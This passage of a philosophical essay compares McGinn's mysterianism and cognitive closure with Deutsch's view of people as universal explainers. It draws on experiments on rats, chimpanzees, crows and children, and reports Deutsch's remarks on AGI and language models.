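McGinn could answer that general relativity still explains physical observations, such as the movements of planets, and that no physical observation requires P. But consciousness researchers record what happens in the brain and also ask people what they experience. Arias Domínguez notes that memory researchers distinguish memories people consciously recall from those that affect behaviour without conscious recall. A theory that had to explain brain recordings and people's reports together might need concepts that the recordings alone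 would never suggest. McGinn can't easily rule this out, because he accepts that people can understand a connection between two things even if they know about each in a different way.

Arias Domínguez goes further and says that the principle of homogeneity assumes what McGinn is trying to prove. This seems right unless McGinn has an independent reason to think that no new concept could connect the physical facts with experience. His main evidence is that people can't imagine how a concept could do this.

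### Does closure undermine naturalism?

In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu (2016) argues that McGinn's reasons for cognitive closure conflict with his claim that consciousness has a natural explanation. McGinn says that no spatial property could explain consciousness but that a property, P, does explain it, so P isn't spatial. But philosophers regard Descartes's theory of an immaterial soul as non-natural because it says that nothing spatial could produce a mind, and Demircioğlu doesn't see why McGinn's theory is any more natural. He also doubts that a non-spatial property could have enough in common with the brain's spatial properties to explain how they give rise to experience.

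McGinn answered part of this in 1993, when he rejected the contrast between natural and non-natural things on the grounds that whatever exists simply exists. Energy has no shape, yet nobody thinks it is supernatural, so a property needn't be obviously spatial to belong to science. But this doesn't explain how a non-spatial P would be connected to brain cells.

Alternatively, McGinn could say that P is spatial but that people can't conceive of it that way. Demircioğlu accepts that this would leave room for a natural explanation, but McGinn would then have to give up the claim that no spatial property explains consciousness. He could say only that people can't imagine how one would.

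### Bafflement and lack of access

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn confuses representational access to the answer with an intuitive grasp of it. They call this grasp psychological understanding, and *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) calls it imaginative understanding. People can have either one without the other.

Ptolemy's theory that the sun goes round the earth makes intuitive sense, but it is false. According to quantum theory, a particle can be in two places at once. Hardly anyone can imagine this, but physicists can still use the theory's equations to describe accurately how particles behave. Similarly, the true theory of consciousness might baffle everyone, including the scientists who discovered it, so the fact that people are baffled doesn't show that they can't find the theory.

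Vlerick and Boudry's objection is a strong one against McGinn's claim that no spatial property could explain consciousness, because he supports that claim by asking what people can imagine. But it doesn't answer the principle of homogeneity, which concerns how people acquire concepts. If that principle were true, people would lack representational access to P as well as imaginative understanding of it. Vlerick and Boudry don't discuss the principle, so their objection needs support from examples like Einstein's.

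McGinn considered and rejected the possibility that people might know P and still be baffled. If God gave people the concept of P, he argued, they would see how brains produce consciousness and would no longer find it mysterious. He therefore treated bafflement as a sign that people don't yet have P. But many physicists find quantum theory baffling even though they have the theory, so bafflement is an unreliable sign.

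The two sides may also disagree about what a theory of consciousness has to do. Suppose scientists had a theory that they could check and use to predict every experience from brain activity, but nobody could see why a particular kind of activity felt the way it did. McGinn would say they had only found correlations and P was still missing. Vlerick and Boudry could accept the theory if it was accurate and its parts supported one another, since they don't require a feeling of insight. They also suggest that the demand for a further link between brain and experience might be a mistake, like asking how an eternal soul gets into a body.

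### An intuition against the record of science

Arias Domínguez concludes that the closure thesis is an intuition and not a proper argument. McGinn partly agrees. In 1993 he asked readers only to take his hypothesis seriously, and said it was their own business whether they believed it.

Arias Domínguez compares this intuition with others that turned out to be wrong. Electricity and magnetism seemed unrelated until Ørsted and Faraday's experiments and Maxwell's equations connected them. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the nineteenth century, couldn't imagine that stars got their energy from anything except gravity. In 1920 Arthur Eddington correctly suggested that it came from nuclear fusion.

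These cases show that even experts can fail to imagine an explanation that people later find. But history can only provide examples of this kind, because if people are closed to a theory, the question it would answer stays open.

McGinn also makes his thesis hard to test against history. Pérez mentions questions that philosophers once asked and scientists have since answered, such as what matter consists of. McGinn replies that such questions were never philosophical in his sense, because they suited human abilities all along. This protects the thesis from counterexamples, but it also means we can't use the thesis to predict which open questions people will never answer.

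### If the mind-body example fails

Even if McGinn is wrong about consciousness, people may be closed to something else. Vlerick and Boudry say they haven't shown that the human mind is open to everything, or even to the answer to the mind-body problem. Demircioğlu agrees with McGinn that if the world doesn't depend on what people can think, some of its properties may be beyond human thought. The Humean mind is also still a coherent example of a mind that can ask a question whose answer it can't understand. But without the mind-body problem as an example, McGinn loses his best reason for thinking that people are in that position.

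McGinn's bat example might still support cognitive closure. If people can't form a concept of what echolocation is like for a bat, they are closed to at least one property. McGinn uses this example against the idea that a creature with reason can use it to grasp every concept. He adds that complexity isn't the obstacle, because he regards such experiences as simple. However, Deutsch's claim is about explanations, so the example counts against him only if understanding some explanation requires knowing what echolocation is like. McGinn assumes that the theory of how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences is such an explanation.

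## Deutsch: people as universal explainers

Deutsch holds that any being able to create explanations can, in principle, understand every explanation. If he is right, any mind that can understand quantum theory could also understand the theory that one day replaces it. His main argument, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, starts from what makes an explanation good.

### Good explanations

For Deutsch, a *good explanation* is hard to vary while still accounting for what people observe. One of his examples of a bad explanation is the Greek myth about winter, in which the harvest goddess Demeter is so sad that she lets nothing grow during the part of each year her daughter Persephone must spend in the underworld. A story in which Demeter was angry, or in which different gods quarrelled, would account for winter equally well. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has its summer during their winter,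 they could have kept the myth by adding that Demeter's grief drives the warmth south.

The tilt of the earth's axis explains the seasons much better. Because of the tilt, each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and gets more direct sunlight. Nobody can replace the tilt with something else and still explain the seasons this way. The tilt also explains, without any adjustment, why Australia's summer comes during Europe's winter.

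A claim can be testable without being a good explanation. *Book Review*, an online summary of Deutsch's book, gives the example that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. Anyone could test this claim, but it isn't worth testing because it doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold or why a kilogram would work better than two.

Deutsch's definition doesn't refer to human beings, and the Earth's tilt would explain winter just as well to a Martian. But a mind has to be able to think of the tilt before it can judge the explanation, and Fodor argued that every mind's structure limits what it can think of. Deutsch therefore also needs to explain where explanations come from.

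### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper. People guess at explanations, criticise their guesses, and use observations to rule out the ones that fail. They don't extract theories from observations. For example, people born in the twentieth century had only seen years that began with 19, but on 31 December 1999 they expected the next year to begin with 20 because they knew how calendars work.

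Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies the idea to learning from other people. Someone who watches a fire-maker cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for. Statistical methods that adjust confidence in a theory as evidence comes in can help her choose between guesses, but Deutsch says they can't supply new ones.

In a review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Howard Barnum (2012) objects to Deutsch's hostility to learning from repeated observation. If Deutsch means that evidence can never make a scientific law more probable, Barnum finds this "deeply problematic". But the universality claim doesn't depend on who is right. Even if evidence does make theories more probable, somebody has to think of a theory before anyone can collect evidence for it, and cognitive closure would prevent people from thinking of it.

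Chomsky agrees that theories go beyond the evidence, but he concludes that innate constraints must restrict the theories people can construct. Deutsch thinks people can narrow down their guesses by criticism, without any idea being permanently out of reach. In his 2019 essay, he says that nobody could prove, without running a thinking program, what it would never think. If the same is true of people, Chomsky can't map the limits of human thought by studying its innate structure. But such limits could still exist. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop, yet some programs do run forever.

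### The jump to universality

Deutsch thinks that no idea is out of reach because of a pattern he finds in the history of technology. People improve a system little by little until one change lets it cover everything in its domain. He calls this a *jump to universality*, and number systems are his clearest example.

A shepherd who keeps a tally makes one stroke for each sheep, so 1,888 sheep take 1,888 strokes. The Roman numeral for that number, MDCCCLXXXVIII, has only 13 letters. But if M, for 1,000, is the largest symbol, a million takes a thousand Ms. The Romans could shorten this by inventing a symbol for a larger number, but they would have to keep inventing symbols as the numbers grew.

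The positional notation people use today has ten digits, and a digit's place determines whether it counts ones, tens, hundreds and so on. With *d* places we can write every whole number up to 10^*d* − 1, so each extra place multiplies the range by ten.

| Number | Tally strokes | Roman letters (M largest) | Decimal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,888 | 1,888 | 13 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 |

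Ten digits and a fixed set of rules are enough to write any whole number, however large. Similarly, a child who knows the products of single digits and the method of long multiplication can multiply any two whole numbers, given enough paper.

Writing made a similar jump. A scribe who uses a separate sign for each word has to invent a new sign whenever somebody coins a word. With an alphabet of 26 letters, people can spell words that nobody has coined yet. MacCaw gives the alphabet as another example of universality in *Universality and APIs*.

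Deutsch adds that a universal system must let its users correct errors, because otherwise small mistakes would build up over a long calculation. Spoken languages form all their words from a small set of sounds, so a listener can tell which sound a speaker meant despite an unfamiliar accent. Criticism similarly lets people correct errors in an explanation before they build on it.

The number example also shows that Deutsch has to establish both that people can reach any explanation and that they can do so in a practical amount of time. A shepherd with enough time could record any whole number as a tally, so tallies are universal in a weak sense. But if reaching some explanations were as slow as tallying to a trillion, people's universality would be of little use to them.

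The other, more serious difficulty is that nobody has an independent definition of all possible explanations to compare with what people can think. By contrast, mathematicians can define the whole numbers without mentioning any notation, and then prove that positional notation covers them all. Number systems therefore show that a simple change can make a system universal, but not that people have made such a jump with explanations.

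### How people might have become universal

Deutsch told Nautilus that evolution can create knowledge only of things that affected whether some gene spread. A bird's genes contain knowledge of how to build a wing, but quasars never affected which birds had more offspring, so evolution couldn't give birds knowledge of quasars. Explanations have no such restriction, so Deutsch thinks people differ in kind from other living things. He guesses that all the abilities involved in explaining arrived together.

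Deutsch suspects that creativity evolved for something much narrower than science. Early humans gained from copying one another's skills, and they could copy complicated behaviour only by guessing what it was for. The same ability later let people guess what stars are made of. If so, human understanding is like positional notation, which is useful for counting sheep but works equally well for numbers of any size.

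If so, Deutsch has an answer to Pinker's argument from evolution. The science journalist John Horgan makes the same argument in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* (Scientific American). Horgan considers Rees's view more scientific than Deutsch's because people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But an ability can be useful far beyond the purpose it evolved for. Horgan's argument makes it surprising if people are universal explainers, but it doesn't give us a reason to think they aren't.

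Deutsch also has to explain why universal explainers explained so little for hundreds of thousands of years. He says early societies suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that most people never tried to improve anything. Small populations and the lack of writing would also have slowed progress, though Deutsch doubts that population was ever the most important factor. He points to how much ancient Athens achieved compared with the rest of the world. His explanation is possible, but people who lived before writing left little evidence of how they treated new ideas.

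If universality comes in a single jump, nearly everyone must have it. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether this could be true of the roughly one in five American adults who, by his figures, can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that, unless they have brain damage, these adults differ from others in what they have learned and want to learn. He compared them with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch answered that parents might be responding to a shared trait that researchers haven't identified.

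That answer is weak because Deutsch doesn't explain what the trait might be, but he doesn't need it to defend universality. Even if genes make some people think faster or remember more, others might still be able to understand the same explanations eventually. Patel's evidence therefore counts much more against Deutsch's view of why people differ than against universality.

In the book, Deutsch also argues from physics that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if no law forbade a change but no knowledge could bring it about, its failure to happen would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, so some law would forbid the change after all. Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't show that people can create the right knowledge. A cleverer species might build a machine using a theory that people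 could never grasp, and the machine would still be achievable with the right knowledge.

### The argument against Rees

Rees suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond the capacity of human brains. Deutsch replies with a dilemma about what "capacity" means.

If Rees means speed and memory, people can make up the shortfall with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. Deutsch likes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

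Deutsch says that if Rees means a difference in kind, which no extra speed or memory would remedy, then Rees is making "just another claim that the world is not explicable". He likens this to an appeal to the supernatural, and says that anyone willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain need never have given up the myth of Persephone. He takes the same view in Sana's 2025 podcast *David Deutsch*, where he compares belief in inaccessible realms to the belief that people can't reach the top of Mount Olympus because gods live there.

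With Patel, Deutsch considered a more specific version of Rees's idea, in which aliens have a brain part that suits them to concepts people lack. Deutsch answered that any part of a brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, and that an artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person with the device could do whatever the aliens do. But a person who needs the device to acquire a concept couldn't acquire it before, so McGinn could accept that the device would work and still say that human minds, as they are now, are closed to the concept. To rule this out, Deutsch would have to show that an ordinary brain could gain the same understanding by running the right program. That depends on whether universal computation amounts to universal understanding.

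### Is a closed theory a supernatural one?

The second half of the dilemma depends on treating "people can't explain it" as if it meant "nothing could explain it". If closure is relative, some other kind of mind could explain what people can't. Monkeys can't form the concept of an electron, but that doesn't make electrons supernatural or the world inexplicable. People's inability to explain something would show that it had no explanation only if people could understand every explanation that any mind could. Deutsch can't assume this when arguing against Rees, because it is what they disagree about.

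Deutsch has a stronger case against absolute closure. An explanation answers somebody's question, so it is hard to see how a theory could be an explanation if no possible mind could understand it. But Rees doesn't need absolute closure. His comparison with chimpanzees suggests relative closure, because people understand the quantum theory that chimpanzees can't.

Suppose people fail to explain winter, and someone suggests that only a superior mind could understand why it comes. Deutsch's best reply, which doesn't rely on the word "supernatural", is that this suggestion fits every failure of explanation equally well, so it doesn't explain any of them. Someone could say the same about tides, eclipses or colds, and could have said it about anything that people now understand but once didn't. By Deutsch's standard, the suggestion is as bad an explanation as the myth.

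He made a similar point when Patel asked what could falsify his view that people can solve all interesting problems. He said no experiment could, because the view is a philosophical theory. But he argued that every proposed exception is a bad explanation unless somebody can say why the problem is insoluble, and he compared unexplained exceptions to suggesting that Patel had just turned into a robot reciting a script. Mathematicians, by contrast, have proofs that certain statements are undecidable, and anyone can follow the steps. Deutsch accepts these limits but denies that they would stop people from understanding the laws of physics. If a law contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could still write the function down and study its properties.

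This is a good reason not to give up on a problem, but it doesn't show that closure is false. Someone who can't find her keys might say they are somewhere she will never look. She could say this after any failed search, and it wouldn't help her find them. Yet some lost keys are in places where nobody ever looks. Similarly, there could be a theory that people will never think of, even if saying so is a useless explanation of why they haven't thought of it yet.

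Deutsch's objection is also less effective against McGinn than against Rees. Rees raises a possibility without identifying anything in human minds that would prevent them from understanding a particular theory. McGinn tries to do what Deutsch asks, by arguing that introspection, perception and inference can't lead to the property that explains consciousness. His argument has serious weaknesses, but it isn't an all-purpose excuse. Deutsch disagrees with him about consciousness as well as about the general principle. He told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that consciousness seemed to him "eminently worth understanding", so he expects that people can explain it.

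Deutsch could add that a limit to human understanding would be arbitrary, because if people can understand relativity and quantum theory, they should be able to understand the next theory too. But there may be a reason for the limit that people don't know. Barnum complains that Deutsch makes some claims too confidently for someone who believes that even the best theories may be false. Barnum's examples come from quantum physics, but universality is also a conjecture, and people could be wrong about how much they can understand.

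### Does anyone understand quantum theory?

Horgan also objects that science may already be running into cognitive limits. He says physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, although most of them can't make sense of it. Physicists were once in a similar position with Newton's gravity.

But Deutsch isn't satisfied with accurate predictions, because he thinks the purpose of science is to explain. He believes the *many-worlds interpretation* explains quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, a particle that could follow several paths follows all of them, in different universes. Horgan replies that very few other physicists find this compelling, and asks whether something can be an explanation if almost nobody else accepts it.

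A good explanation can have very few supporters, as every new explanation does at first. Physicists who reject the many-worlds interpretation usually understand what it claims, so their disagreement isn't evidence of cognitive closure. But Horgan does show that people can have a very successful theory without agreeing on what it explains. Deutsch's thesis would be much easier to defend, though much less interesting, if it required only theories that work.

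On the Sana podcast, Deutsch gave an example from quantum computation, a field he helped to found. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list in fewer steps than an ordinary computer needs. Deutsch said he could follow the algorithm line by line and prove that it works, but had no intuition of why. He took this as a sign that there may be more kinds of quantum algorithm to discover. Textbooks often picture the algorithm as a series of small rotations towards the right answer, so what one expert finds unintuitive may be clearer to someone who looks at it differently.

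### Machines that would be people

Deutsch uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a machine that can create explanations as people do. In the book he called this "AI". He guesses that any such machine would be a person, by which he means any being that can create new explanations, whatever it is made of.

Deutsch concludes from this that artificial scientists and mathematicians will never use concepts that humans are inherently unable to understand. They might think faster or remember more, but people could use the same technology to catch up. He therefore rejects the worry that such machines might be to people as people are to insects. This conclusion depends on people being universal explainers. If they aren't, a machine might still become one.

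In a 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could simulate anything the laws of physics allow, including a brain. Yet he said researchers had made no progress towards it in sixty years, which he blamed on mistaken ideas about knowledge. He thought a single new idea might be enough, because humans can explain things and apes can't, so the information needed for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

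Deutsch doesn't think that better imitation or special-purpose skill will lead to AGI. He gives the example of chess programs, and says that every improvement since Turing designed one in 1948 has come from narrowing the program's search to moves likely to lead to a win. A person can also decide to lose, play the most interesting move, or invent another game. A chess program plays well because its designers have excluded these options, so Deutsch regards this kind of AI as the opposite of AGI.

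Patel objected that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level, were closer to blank networks than to the hand-built chess engines of the 1990s. Deutsch accepted that a network might work out how to win at chess. But he said most economic value comes from new ideas, such as the idea that people would want smartphones, and that only an AGI could have such ideas. So a more capable learner needn't be a person in his sense, and his claim that people and AGIs are equals doesn't directly apply to it. He would still expect that people could explain how it worked.

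The history of number systems complicates Deutsch's claim that imitation isn't a path to AGI. Positional notation came after a long series of limited systems, and people developed it by changing the rules of notation they already had. Adding more Roman symbols would never have produced it, which supports Deutsch. But a limited system can be the starting point for a universal one, and he expects AGI to begin from "something much less powerful". If the change comes suddenly, we can't judge from the failings of existing programs how far away AGI is.

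### What Deutsch has said about recent systems

By 2025 Deutsch was using large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and estimated that they let him write about twice as fast. He told his Sana interviewers that the models were going in "a great direction", but that this was "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. One interviewer argued that if a program's output looks like human thought, the simplest explanation is that the program does what people do. Deutsch denied that the models' output looked like human thought. He added that people also do many things without creating knowledge, such as adding 357 to 753 in their heads.

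When asked what would be a sign of AGI, Deutsch said it would be a book or paper, not a machine. The book or paper would explain what general intelligence is, so that others could write a program that had it. He wanted to see this theory more than he wanted to see an AGI.

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered Deutsch a different kind of sign. Altman was on stage in Berlin at the headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer, and Deutsch joined by video from Oxford, as TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* recounts. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose this one, but it would still look like a language model.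 Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes the question at length. Asked whether that would convince him, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

Windows Central reported that Deutsch had agreed to a definitive test for AGI. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, however, he explains that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations. If a model solved quantum gravity, its reasons for taking up the problem would therefore matter as much as its solution.

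This small concession doesn't change Deutsch's position. In 2019 he had said that people would probably know an AGI when they saw one, although he doubted that any formal test could identify it. In Berlin he accepted that something that looked like a language model could turn out to be an AGI, but he didn't say that any existing model was close. His criterion would be hard to apply, because a language model can already produce a plausible story about why it chose a problem, and Deutsch hasn't said how to tell whether such a story is true.

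Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a similar standard. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, describes Hassabis's "Einstein test" of whether a model with only the evidence Einstein had could rediscover relativity. In June 2026 the answer was still "probably not". *Quantum Physicist on the AI Bottleneck* (2026), an April post on a private blog, attributes to Deutsch the same view he held in 2019, that a true AI would create and test its own explanations and would be more like a person than a tool. This second-hand summary is only weak evidence of what Deutsch thinks about the systems of 2026.

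## What the comparison with animals and children shows

Deutsch thinks people differ in kind from every other animal. Believers in permanent human limits usually assume the opposite. As Boudry (2017) summarises their view in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?*, the mysterians expect some problems to be beyond people, just as prime numbers and polyphonic music will always be beyond a dog. They consider it a kind of arrogance to deny this.

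### The argument from other species

The comparison becomes an argument if we write out its steps:

1. Every other species has concepts that its members cannot form.
2. Human beings are a species.
3. Nothing about human beings exempts them from the pattern.
4. So there are concepts that human beings cannot form.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. Deutsch rejects the third because he thinks the ability to create explanations exempts people from such limits. McGinn defends it by arguing that minds, like bodies, are biological products and so come in different shapes and sizes. But a creature can naturally evolve an ability that none of its ancestors had, as the first flying insects did.

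Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, thinks McGinn means the analogy with monkeys to show only that human closure is a possibility worth taking seriously. He compares it with an argument of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who reasoned that other planets might have life because, like the earth, they get light from the sun and have moons. Such an argument depends on the similarity being relevant. If two books have covers of the same colour and one is good, that is no reason to think the other is. The similarity between human and monkey brains is more relevant than that, but the two sides disagree about whether it is relevant enough to support the argument.

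In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) turns the analogy into a statistical argument using Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has been true in all *n* cases so far, it has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being true in the next. Wolpert says we can be sure that none of the billions of other species that have lived on earth could fully understand physical reality, since none could understand even human science. With a billion species, the rule gives humans about one chance in a billion of being the exception.

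Wolpert admits that this calculation is crude. It would also give people one chance in a billion of being able to do algebra, since no other species can. Laplace's rule applies only when we have no reason to think the next case differs from the earlier ones, which is the premise in dispute. Wolpert also counts other species as deficient because they can't understand human science, and people plainly differ from them in this respect.

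Wolpert also argues from evolution that, because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should have given people only the least intelligence they needed to survive on the savannah. Like Pinker's argument, this makes it puzzling that people discovered quantum theory. Wolpert acknowledges this, and suggests that the distance between Stone Age thinking and modern science may look large only because people can't see how much lies beyond both.

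### The prime-number maze

Chomsky illustrates the analogy with rats. He says they can't run prime-number mazes, however much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime number. He cites no experiment and doesn't describe the maze, and nobody seems to have published a study of one.

A prime-number maze is easy to design. Suppose a corridor has numbered doors along one side, with food behind doors 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and so on. The rat would have to count the doors and also tell which counts divide into equal groups. It should skip the ninth door, for instance, because nine is three threes.

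A corridor that never changed wouldn't test whether a rat had the concept of a prime number, since the rat could memorise which doors had food. The experimenter would have to lengthen the corridor and see whether a rat trained on the first twelve doors chose 13, 17 and 19 and skipped 15. Even a high score could mislead, because a rat that chose every odd-numbered door would be right about sixteen of the first twenty doors and wrong only about 1, 2, 9 and 15.

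Researchers have tested rats on numerical rules simpler than one based on primes. Boing Boing's *Are you smarter than a rat* (2015) describes a maze with eleven arms, designed by a researcher named Brewer, in which rats got food only if they went down every third arm, as if moving round a clock from one to four to seven. The rats found this hard to learn, and after the first circuit they also had to remember which arms they had already visited. But the step between correct arms was always the same, whereas the gaps between primes vary, so a rat could not get from each prime to the next by repeating one movement.

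In the prime-number corridor, someone who had never heard of primes might do no better than a rat, and many people who had heard of them wouldn't think of counting doors. But people can learn the rule from somebody else in one sentence, and then use pencil and paper to work out whether to open door 101. Chomsky's claim is about what training can achieve, so the fair comparison is between rats and people who have had lessons. He is probably right about the rats, but his claim is a guess about how an experiment would turn out.

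Some animals respond to prime numbers in a way. Periodical cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years. *Are prime numbers special?* (2022), a review of primes in the life sciences that includes experiments on newly hatched chicks, suggests that primes have distinctive natural properties that existed before people understood them. But a cicada doesn't need the concept of a prime to have a 17-year life cycle. And if a chick could tell seven dots from nine because nine dots form three equal groups, it might still not recognize that fifteen dots also form equal groups.

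### Same and different in apes, crows and children

Psychologists have better evidence about another abstract concept, sameness. In a *relational matching task*, the animal sees a sample pair, such as two identical cups, and chooses between two other pairs, say two identical shoes or a ball and a key. The shoes are correct because, like the cups, they are identical to each other. If the sample is a pair of different objects, the mismatched pair is correct. The correct pair looks nothing like the sample, so matching objects by appearance doesn't help. An animal that guesses will be right half the time.

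Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) gave this task to four chimpanzees. Until then, only chimpanzees with language training had passed it, and only one of the four, Sarah, had such training. The other three had learned to use one token for "same" and another for "different". The experimenters rewarded every choice, right or wrong, so the animals couldn't learn the answers from the rewards. The three matched the relations about as well as Sarah did.

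In earlier work, infant chimpanzees without tokens failed to match relations, although the way they handled new pairs of objects showed that they noticed whether the relation had changed. A token may help by standing for a relation, so that the chimpanzee can match one token to another much as it would match two cups. This interpretation is plausible but unproven, because the token study had only four animals and no matched group without tokens.

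Young children have the same difficulty. In *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task*, Christie and Gentner (2014) found that children under four failed the task, even when the experimenters initially told them whether their answers were right. They did better when the experimenters used words that drew attention to the relation.

But not every animal needs symbols to match relations. Smirnova and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, trained two hooded crows to match items by colour, shape or number. When first given the relational task, the crows chose the correct pairs well above chance, without tokens or any training in matching relations.

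Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's Mistake*, doubt that such successes show an understanding of relations. An animal could pass by noticing how much variety a display contains, since two shoes have none and a ball and a key have some. Pigeons find it easier to tell "same" from "different" when a display has sixteen pictures than when it has two, as expected if they were responding to variety. Penn and his colleagues argue that only people can think about a relation apart from how the related things look, and that Darwin was wrong to call the difference between human and animal minds one of degree.

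Newer results are mixed. Liao and colleagues (2022) trained crows to peck brackets in nested order, closing the inner pair before the outer pair. The crows extended the pattern to new brackets about as well as children had in a similar study. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) asked people and baboons to pick the one four-sided figure that differed from the rest. French adults, preschoolers, and Namibian adults with little schooling all found this much easier when the shapes were regular, such as squares. The baboons learned the task, but regular shapes did not make it easier for them.

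These experiments suggest that a species' untrained performance is a poor guide to its limits. Chimpanzees' failure at relational matching looked like a fixed limit until experimenters gave them tokens. If there were a human equivalent, people might fail at something for centuries because they lacked a suitable symbol, and this would be a bias in McGinn's sense rather than closure.

However, no chimpanzee has gone from using a token for "same" to grasping the concept of a prime number, as ordinary children do within a few years of passing the same test. Deutsch can take this as a sign that people have something other animals lack. But even a sharp difference wouldn't show that people can understand everything, just as Roman numerals are far better than tally marks but still aren't universal.

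### Monkeys are not baffled

Daniel Dennett thinks the analogy overlooks an important difference, which is that people understand questions about free will and consciousness well enough to be puzzled by them. McGinn says that monkeys can't grasp the concept of an electron. Dennett answers that they can't understand the question either, so the monkey "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". *A Study on McGinn's Mysterianism* (Işıkgil, 2016) quotes Dennett's challenge to McGinn to produce animals or people who are baffled by a question and would remain baffled if they heard the true answer. McGinn's Humean mind fits this description, but it is imaginary, and Dennett wants a real case.

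Language matters here because it lets people form an unlimited number of questions and answers. Dennett imagines a library containing every possible book. One of its books must be the best explanation of free will in fewer than 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. He asks why people couldn't understand that book if they can understand every sentence in it.

This argument has two weaknesses. The best book on the subject might still be a poor one, just as the library must contain a best non-mathematical account of quantum theory, however poor. A reader could also follow every sentence without understanding the whole, as with the line-by-line proof about odd numbers.

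Dennett accepts that there are things people will never know, but he expects this to be because the universe will run down first, not because people lack the concepts to understand them.

Kriegel makes a stronger claim than Dennett. Rats don't understand trigonometry, and trigonometric problems don't trouble them. Kriegel thinks these two facts are connected. Someone who understands the question "Does John love Mary?" must also understand its possible answers, "John loves Mary" and "John does not love Mary". More generally, he holds that a question's set of possible answers determines which question it is. Bevandić (2017) explains in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* that Kriegel concludes that people who can't conceive of any possible solution to the problem of consciousness don't fully understand the problem.

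Kriegel thinks that people have no clue about consciousness and don't know why they have none. But he thinks they are missing a discovery that they could understand if somebody made it.

### Closure without questions

Demircioğlu replies that some animals are closed to things for reasons that have nothing to do with questions. A dog can't think that it is Tuesday, but perhaps it could if it had a language in which to ask what day it was. He calls this *linguistic* closure. A colour-blind animal's closure to redness is *non-linguistic*, because learning to ask about redness wouldn't help it. Dogs, after all, recognise smells without asking questions about them. If animals are subject to non-linguistic closure, people's ability to ask questions doesn't show that people are exempt from it.

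The reply succeeds against Dennett and Kriegel's objection as they stated it. But the examples of non-linguistic closure concern perception, and people have often found out about things they can't perceive. Physicists, for example, have an accurate theory of ultraviolet light, though nobody can see it as a bee does. One might object that failing to perceive a colour isn't a cognitive limit, but Işıkgil reports Demircioğlu's answer that perception is a low-level kind of cognition. Even if that is right, the analogy still lacks an animal whose problem is like the one McGinn attributes to people.

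Demircioğlu's objection to Kriegel's claim about questions and answers is stronger. A person who can count only to ten and has never heard of pounds can ask how much John weighs without being able to understand the answer "150 pounds". A child can ask where something is when the full answer involves the theory of relativity. Asking "What is an F?" requires only the concept F, but understanding the answer "An F is a G" also requires the concept G. Demircioğlu adds that someone who has only heard the word "space-time" can ask what physicists mean by it. People's ability to ask a question is therefore little evidence that they could understand the answer.

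Kriegel's best example is a yes-or-no question, whose possible answers use only the words of the question. McGinn and Deutsch are concerned with questions about why or how something happens, and the answers to these often need new concepts. Bevandić sets out a further point from Demircioğlu's reply to Kriegel, *Human Cognitive Closure and Mysterianism* (2017). McGinn can agree with Kriegel that people don't fully understand the mind-body problem, because someone who lacks the concepts to solve the problem might well lack the concepts to state it clearly too.

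None of these examples quite meets Dennett's challenge, because none is a real case of someone who can ask for an explanation but could never learn to understand it. The child can grow up and study relativity, and the person who can count to ten can learn larger numbers. McGinn himself says that children can often appreciate a problem whose solution they can't formulate, but adds "at least for a while". A colour-blind person who asks what it is like to see red may never find out, but that person lacks an experience, and not obviously an explanation. The examples do show that understanding a question doesn't guarantee understanding its answer now.

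Bevandić thinks people may be in the child's position. He distinguishes cognitive closure from what he calls conceptual closure, in which people lack the concepts they need but could develop them. The two conditions would feel the same to the people in them. In conceptual closure, work on another problem might supply the missing concepts, as the theory of electromagnetism did for the nature of light.

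### Questions nobody can ask

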